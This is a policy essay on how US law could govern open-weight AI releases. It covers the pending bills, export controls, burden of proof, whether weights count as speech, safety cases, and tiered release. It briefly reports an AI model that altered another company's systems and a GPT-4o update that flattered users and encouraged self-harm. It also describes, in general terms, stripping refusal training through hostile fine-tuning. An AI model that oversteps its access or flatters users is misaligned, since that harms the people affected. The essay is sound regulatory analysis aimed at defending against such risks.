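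Evaluators inside a company are well placed to judge removable safeguards because they can work with the weights before anyone else has them. They could train the model to stop refusing requests, try to restore knowledge that was filtered out, and measure how much effort each takes. But the federal standard would still have to specify whether they should judge the model as shipped or after such changes. If it required only that the model refuse dangerous requests as shipped, even very good evaluators would approve models whose safeguards anyone could remove the day after release.

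The bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would set a minimum that states could exceed. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, argues in the same statement that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before systems go into wide use, which puts at least part of the burden on the developer. For open weights, a regulator could reasonably treat wide use as beginning when the files go online.

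The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This fits accidents like the one in which Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems. It is less clear that a developer would be liable when someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack another person, since the model is then doing what its user intended. Stan reports that the September Senate draft included a general duty of care, which might cover such attacks. Removing refusals is cheap and well documented, so a court could find that the developer should have foreseen it.

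Hashim and colleagues think the bill's main weakness is timing. The Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so they could match the hacking skills of today's best closed models well before routine testing began. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was hardly faster. It would have made outside assessments compulsory a year after the first assessor got a licence, and the licensing rules alone could have taken 180 days.

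Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Of the three, it puts the burden of proof most plainly on the developer, who can't release the model until the regulator is satisfied. If approval of a hosted model also allowed the developer to publish its weights, the regulator would have approved that release partly because of filters and account bans that the published model lacks. Congress could avoid this by adopting the FRONTIER Act's definition and treating publication of the weights as a separate release.

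The differences are easiest to see in a single case. Take the earlier example of a model that scores zero on a test of planning a biological attack as shipped, and 30 per cent after testers remove its refusals and train it for harm. That model used 3 × 10^25 operations, so the FRONTIER Act would not apply at all. Suppose instead that it used 1.2 × 10^26 and that all three bills covered it:

| Bill | What could happen before the weights go out | What could go wrong |
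|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer publishes its own risk assessment, and the largest companies also have an outside assessor | Nobody has to run the test that produces the 30 per cent score |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators can run that test, and the Secretary can block the release | The federal standard may count the shipped model's zero |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator can refuse approval | A licence based on the hosted version may also cover the weights |

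Under any of the three bills, a regulator could either withhold this model or allow its release. Hashim and colleagues mainly compare who tests a model and who can block it, and they don't discuss open weights. For a model with removable safeguards, one sentence requiring a test after hostile fine-tuning would probably matter more than whether the testers are government or private.

### What export controls can do once weights are public

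Export controls let a government require a licence before certain goods or information go abroad, and they can apply to weights that a company keeps private. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. American export controls generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, and the rule likewise left out published weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

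The 2025 rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, which follows the logic of marginal risk. Under this exemption, each strong open release, including those by Chinese companies outside Washington's control, would have loosened the controls on closed models. Comparing models by overall power could also miss a danger specific to biology, as the EU's security exemption could.

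An export licence requirement cannot control model weights that an American developer has already published. A foreign laboratory that has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without any further transfer from the United States. A rule could in theory treat the first posting as an export, because people abroad can download it. But that would in practice ban publication, which would raise free-speech problems, and the rule would not apply to models that Moonshot or Z.ai publishes from China.

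The government keeps some control over people and equipment. Export rules already restrict how Americans may support foreign weapons programmes, whatever software those programmes use. Controls on advanced chips can make it harder for a foreign group to run or retrain a very large model. These chip controls are a substantial obstacle to using a model as demanding as Kimi K3, a much smaller obstacle to running Muse Spark Open, and hardly an obstacle to using the small altered models that run on a laptop.

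Chip controls can also slow the training of the next open-weight model, which may be their most useful effect here. But they make training harder for every purpose, including harmless ones, and they don't make existing weights any less dangerous. Smugglers may also evade them. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Smuggling chips is still harder than sharing an altered model, because smugglers have to obtain and move every chip, while one person can supply the model to everyone who wants a copy.

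## What developers should have to prove

Even if a law requires a test after hostile fine-tuning, the testers may still not know whether the model is dangerous. Whether the weights are released then depends on who has the burden of proof and how high the standard is.

### Three separate questions

People often say that the burden should be on the developer, as if that were a single rule. It combines answers to three questions:

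- Who has to bring the evidence?
- Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
- How convincing does the evidence have to be?

A regulator could make the developer run every test and hand over the results, but still be required to allow the release unless the results show that the model is dangerous. Or the government could pay for all the testing and keep the weights private until the tests show that the model is safe.

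Suppose the regulator concludes that there is a 10 per cent chance that the altered model is dangerous. If the government has to show that the model is probably dangerous, the developer can publish the weights. If the developer has to show that the model is probably safe, it can still publish them, because 90 per cent is over half. Shifting the burden of proof makes no difference in this case, and only a higher standard of proof would keep the weights private.

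The decision rule from the worked example suggests how high the standard should be. If B is the benefit of a release and L is the harm it would add if the model is dangerous, publishing is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below B/L. The regulator should therefore be at least 1 − B/L sure that the model is safe:

| Added harm if the model is dangerous | Confidence in safety needed |
|---|---|
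| 2 times the benefit | 50% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not", suits only the top row. In the worked example, the added harm was 28 times the benefit, so a regulator would need to be about 96 per cent confident. Nobody can measure confidence that precisely, but a regulator who applied the civil standard to a possible pandemic would clearly be asking for too little proof.

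### Who should bring the evidence

There is a very strong case for making the developer provide the evidence. Before release, only the developer has the weights, the training data and the records of how it made the model. A government that had to build its own case would need to get these from the developer anyway. And if a developer could release the weights whenever there was little evidence, it would have a good reason not to look for any.

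It is harder to decide who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument for ruling against the developer is that a release is permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

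Özcan and colleagues would release a model's weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They accept that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights by mid-2025, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far, because years of releases without a catastrophe are some evidence that models of the same ability are safe, though they are little evidence about much more capable ones.

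People who would put the burden of proof on the government argue that in a free society people may publish unless the state shows a good reason to stop them. They add that large companies can afford a long approval process more easily than small ones. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices a useful model they blocked.

They also object that a developer can't prove a negative. No test could show that nobody will ever misuse a model. But the developer can make a narrower claim that testers can check and might find false, for example that a team with $1 million and three months could not raise the model's score on a specific test above 15 per cent.

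### Whether weights count as speech

In the United States, the argument from liberty is also a constitutional one. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that restrict speech before it is published. If weights are speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The main precedents concern ordinary software. In the 1990s a professor named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the program's source code was expressive because cryptographers read such code to learn each other's ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding.

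*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that weights are more like object code, the form of a program that computers read. People discuss training algorithms but don't discuss trillions of parameters one at a time. Rozenshtein (2024) draws the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

The precedent is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, pointed out in February 2026 that the Ninth Circuit judges had expressed no opinion on it. In 2001, the Second Circuit presumed that object code is protected when programmers use it to communicate with one another, but still upheld a law that restricted software for unlocking DVDs.

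Defense Distributed, a company that shares computer files for 3D-printed firearms, challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to unlicensed residents. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever claims its protection must show that the particular use communicates ideas. It said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who uses it and how, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it gave too little detail on these points in its complaint.

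Under that test, the same weights might be protected in one setting and not in another. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer that publishes them for this reason is arguably conveying information to people. But most people who download a model want to run it. The developer would have the burden of proving an expressive use.

The Supreme Court may replace this test. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code in general or only code with further signs of expressiveness. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the court told New Jersey to answer by 26 October. A single justice can ask for a response, so the request doesn't mean the court will hear the case.

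Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, takes a much broader view of the protection. He argues that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. The government would find it much easier to defend a rule aimed at biological weapons.

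### What a licensing system would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible, because the protections are useful anyway and a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after developers had come to rely on it. Mark and Scher list four that courts have required when officials license speech:

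- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

They add that a system would not need these safeguards if it were content-neutral, meaning that it ignored the subject of the speech. That is slightly too generous to the government, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a content-neutral permit system for events in Chicago's parks needed adequate standards and effective review by a court. A test for help with biological weapons might not be content-neutral anyway, since it concerns a particular subject.

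The last item on the list concerns only who must justify a refusal, so the law could still require the developer to provide the evidence. It could treat an application as incomplete until the developer has run the required tests. The regulator would then have, say, 60 days to decide, and would have to defend any refusal in court.

The government would not necessarily have to prove that the model will cause a catastrophe. Congress could make the refusal depend on whether the altered model scored above a published limit, which is far easier to prove. Setting that limit would require Congress to decide how much caution is justified. A court might think this moves the burden back to the developer, so this approach could still fail in court.

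The standards for a compulsory licence would have to be public, because a developer can't follow a standard it isn't allowed to read. The framework for the federal government's voluntary reviews is unpublished, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

A ban on publishing a particular model would face a higher legal bar than licensing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Harm from published weights could well be irreparable, but it is hard to call it direct or immediate when someone else has to alter the model and then misuse it.

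In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. An order against publishing weights would become just as useless once one copy was public.

Requiring developers to publish their test results could also raise a First Amendment problem, because it forces them to speak. xAI has made this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, but Lawfare reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Requiring developers to give the results to a regulator in confidence would probably be safer legally, but outside experts could not then check them.

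### What a safety case would contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a weight release, it might look like this:

| Part | Example for an invented model |
|---|---|
| Claim | For two years, the weights will not give anyone outside a state laboratory substantial new help with a biological attack |
| Assumed attacker | Five people who can retrain models, with $1 million and three months, who may publish what they make |
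| Worst-case result | 9% on a test of planning such an attack, where the limit is 15% |
| Outside tampering tests | Two separate teams with full access reached 11% and 12% |
| What would refute it | Anyone within the budget reaches 15%, or a trial shows that the altered model substantially helps novices |

A developer's claim about safeguards must cover a stated period, because tampering gets easier and tools improve. It should also address harm rather than just refusal rates, which describe only the model as shipped. The assumed attackers should include people who would share a tampered model, as well as novices who only type prompts.

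Outside testers need access to the weights because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, auditors who can only send prompts to a model can't assess what someone could do by modifying it. The institute's researchers rate full-access audits and careful selection of training data as two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight models, though they call these ratings best guesses. If the developer relies on a data filter, the testers should also see what it removed, since an attacker would try to put that material back. The regulator should choose the testers, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result.

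Before testing starts, the developer should write down what results would refute its claim. Otherwise it can explain away a bad result, for instance by arguing that the testers were unrealistically skilled. If someone refutes the claim after release, the weights stay public, but hosting sites can stop offering them and defenders get a warning. The developer also can't use the same argument for its next model.

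### What 60 failed attacks prove

A safety case may include evidence that testers tried to break a safeguard and never succeeded. There is a statistical limit to what this evidence can prove.

If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p reasonably consistent with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 failures, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 5 per cent.

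A rate that low could still be dangerous when many people try:

| Failed attempts in testing | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance, at that rate, that at least one of 500 attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 14,200 | 0.02% | 10% |

If each attack on a trillion-parameter model cost $30,000 in computing, 60 attempts would cost $1.8 million, which a large developer could easily afford. The 14,200 attempts in the last row would cost about $426 million, as much as developing a leading model.

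Even these figures are too optimistic, because real attackers learn from each other and get better tools. Sixty failed attempts with a poor method may show only that the method is poor. Testers should therefore spend most of their budget trying different approaches and improving the best ones, even though the 3/n formula then no longer strictly applies.

A developer also needs a reason to expect the safeguard to hold against methods nobody has tried. The best reason would be that the model never learned the dangerous material and has little general ability to use it. The failure of the developer's testers to find a way around the safeguard is a much weaker reason.

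### Drugs designed to deter abuse

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long experience with protections that users try to defeat. Some opioid painkillers come in tablets that are hard to crush or dissolve, so that people can't easily snort or inject them. The FDA calls these products "abuse-deterrent", and its 2015 guidance sets out four categories of evidence. Each has a rough equivalent for weights:

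| FDA category | What researchers measure | Equivalent for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory manipulation | How easily people can defeat the tablet's protection | Hostile fine-tuning and other tampering |
| 2. Drug levels in the body | How much of the drug a tampered tablet delivers, and how fast | How much dangerous ability returns |
| 3. Clinical abuse potential | How much experienced users like the tampered product | Whether the altered model helps people carry out a harmful task |
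| 4. Studies after sale | Whether abuse and overdoses fall in the real world | Misuse of the model and its altered copies |

A company normally needs evidence from the first three categories before it can describe a deterrent effect on the label, and the label specifies which kinds of abuse the product deters. A regulator could copy this rule for weights and let a developer claim resistance only to the kinds of tampering that testers have tried. Open-weight developers have published little evidence in category 1 and almost none in category 3.

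Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, shows how a safeguard can go wrong. In 2012 its maker, Endo, introduced a crush-resistant version that the FDA had approved as equivalent to the original. In 2013 the FDA refused to let Endo label it abuse-deterrent, partly because people could still easily prepare it for injection. But the drug stayed on sale, and many people who had snorted the old version began to inject the new one. Doctors linked injecting it to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana and to a serious blood disorder. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, and Endo agreed the next month.

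The FDA was right not to give the safeguard credit, but a harmful product still reached the market. The new version had seemed no worse than the one it replaced. A new model may likewise seem no worse than those people can already download. The safeguard also changed how people misused the drug. Users frustrated by a model's refusals could similarly switch to altered copies that refuse nothing, so testers should look at what people do after a safeguard blocks them.

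A developer should have to meet a higher standard before release than a drug company does. Each person who wants to abuse a tablet has to defeat its protection again, while one person can remove a model's safeguards for everybody. Tablets also run out after the company stops making them, so even a late withdrawal works. The FDA could therefore wait for category 4 evidence about Opana ER, but a regulator who waits for the same evidence about weights can do very little with it.

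### Guns that owners can readily restore

American firearms law puts more weight on what an object can become. The federal definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In 1973 an appeals court applied that definition to a gun that would have taken a full working day to restore in a properly equipped machine shop. By that standard, training a model to refuse harmful requests would not count as a safeguard, because people can undo that training in much less time.

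Another federal definition covers weapons that someone can readily convert into working firearms. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) extended its rules to some gun kits and unfinished parts. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists the factors the ATF weighs when deciding whether someone can readily finish a part: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. A developer should state a similar budget of skill, data, computing and time for a safeguard.

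The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in 2025, but it considered only whether Congress had given the ATF the authority to issue it. In August 2026 a Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, held that key parts were unconstitutionally vague, because a seller can't tell when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. His order protects only Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

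The Third Circuit had rejected a similar complaint about New Jersey's law on files that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. The court thought that whether a file could be used this way was a clear question of fact, even if some cases would be hard to prove. An AI law would be safer from legal challenge if it set a numerical threshold. A law covering "a model that someone can readily make dangerous" would be open to the objection that succeeded in Texas. A developer could tell much more easily whether the law covered its model if the threshold were a score above 15 per cent after testers had spent $1 million.

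The number also gives the law a definite cut-off, which the word "readily" leaves undefined. With enough training, a person can make almost any model dangerous, just as a person can turn a block of steel into a gun with enough metalwork. Without a cut-off, the law would cover almost every model.

But a restored machine gun is still one gun, and everyone understands its danger. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous an altered model is, so a regulator has to measure its abilities as well as how easily it can be altered. Under firearms law, officials who classify a weapon can then require a licence, a serial number or a background check for each sale. None of this works for a file that people copy freely, so a regulator who classifies a model as dangerous has little choice but to keep the weights private.

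### A burden that rises with capability

A single burden of proof would be too heavy for a small translation model or too light for a model that can help design a virus. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Their paper *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Developers could share capable models under the right conditions, but would restrict or withhold them if misuse were a credible threat.

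A regulator could put the idea into practice with three tiers, based on what a model can do after testers alter it:

| Tier | Altered model | What the developer brings | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Far below the danger limit | One cheap standard test | Release |
| Middle | Near the limit | A larger test by an outside team | Host the model and test again |
| High | Above the limit unless a safeguard holds | A full safety case, with two outside teams | Withhold |

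In principle, the high tier could also place a burden of proof on the government. The government would first have to show that the model exceeds the limit with the safeguard removed. The developer would then have to prove that the safeguard holds, much as a defendant who claims self-defence may have to bring evidence of it.

Developers could release a model in stages while the evidence is incomplete. Both the UK AI Security Institute and Casper and colleagues recommend this, with the developer watching how people use the model at each stage. A developer might start with outside testers, then offer a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines, and publish the weights last. The fine-tuning stage is especially useful because researchers have already undone safeguards through such services, and the developer can still close the service if someone undoes them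 there.

Some developers might want to give the weights to vetted organisations before everyone else, but weights shared this way can easily leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. A regulator should therefore treat limited distribution of weights as almost the same as publication, unless the recipients run the model on machines that prevent the weights from being copied elsewhere.

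Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI openness into components such as computing, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). A developer that has to withhold its weights could still publish its code and much of its data, which would preserve some of the benefit for researchers.

### Three models under the tiers

Take a test of planning a biological attack, with a limit of 15 per cent that already includes a safety margin.

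If a weak model built to translate text on a phone scores 3 per cent on the standard test after hostile fine-tuning, its developer can file the result and publish the weights a few days later without saying anything about safeguards. The main risk is that the standard test covers the wrong subject. If a model was trained on virology, its developer should have to test it on virology, however small it is.

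A middling model scores 14 per cent, just under the 15 per cent limit. But the test has only 200 questions, so random variation means the true score could be anywhere from about 9 to 19 per cent, and the chance that it is below 15 per cent is only about 66 per cent. If a dangerous release would do four times as much harm as the benefit, the regulator needs that chance to be at least 75 per cent, so the developer hosts the model while an outside team runs a larger test. If the model scores 14 per cent again, this time on 2,000 questions, the chance rises to about 90 per cent and the developer can release the weights. If the outside team instead finds a better way to alter the model and it scores 18 per cent, the developer can't release them.

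A highly capable model scores zero as shipped and 45 per cent once testers remove its refusals. The developer can't publish it on the strength of refusal training, so it trains a new version without the hazardous biology. Outside teams then attack the new version with increasing budgets:

| Spent on the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4% |
| $100,000 | 8% |
| $1 million | 13% |

The model passes when an attacker has $1 million to spend. But the score has risen by four or five points with each tenfold increase in spending, so $10 million would probably take it past the limit. The decision then depends on whether anyone with that much money would alter the model and publish the result. If the harm from a failure would be 100 times the benefit of release, the regulator needs to be 99 per cent confident that nobody will do this, which no test of the model can establish.

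At present, the high tier would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, and its supporters should admit this. A developer could still get out of the tier by making a model that is much less capable in the dangerous subject and stays that way under every attack within the testers' budget, but proving this would take far better evidence than anyone has published.

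### Small developers and releases from abroad

Tests in the low tier shouldn't cost more than the models themselves, though small developers could reasonably fear that they would. An attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about $200 of computing, so five would cost about $1,000 plus staff time. A government laboratory could run the standard test free of charge. A firm that fine-tunes a model somebody else has already tested should have to test only for what the fine-tuning might have added.

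Exempting companies by revenue would be a mistake, because a start-up can build a dangerous biology model. Delay is the more serious problem for a small firm, which may run out of money while it waits. A deadline for decisions would help, and in the low tier the law could treat a missed deadline as approval. That would be reckless in the high tier, so there the law should instead let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

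Developers abroad can ignore the whole system. If a Chinese company publishes a model equivalent to one that an American company had to withhold, the American company should be able to reapply and argue that its release would add little risk. It should have to show that attackers can use the foreign model in practice, and the regulator should also compare the release with what was available on a fixed date.

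Governments can still impose some of the burden on foreign models through companies within their reach. They could require cloud providers and large businesses to see a safety case before offering customers a highly capable model, wherever it came from. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. New Jersey's gun-file law goes further and, according to Edwards, could expose a host to criminal charges for a resident's download even if the server is overseas. A state can write a similar law for weights, but it will rarely be able to arrest an overseas host.

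A ban on downloading foreign weights would again raise a First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher note that the amendment also protects people who receive speech, and the Supreme Court has applied that protection even to foreign propaganda sent to Americans. If weights are speech, an American researcher could argue for a right to receive them from Moonshot, even though Moonshot, operating in China, might have no First Amendment right to send them.
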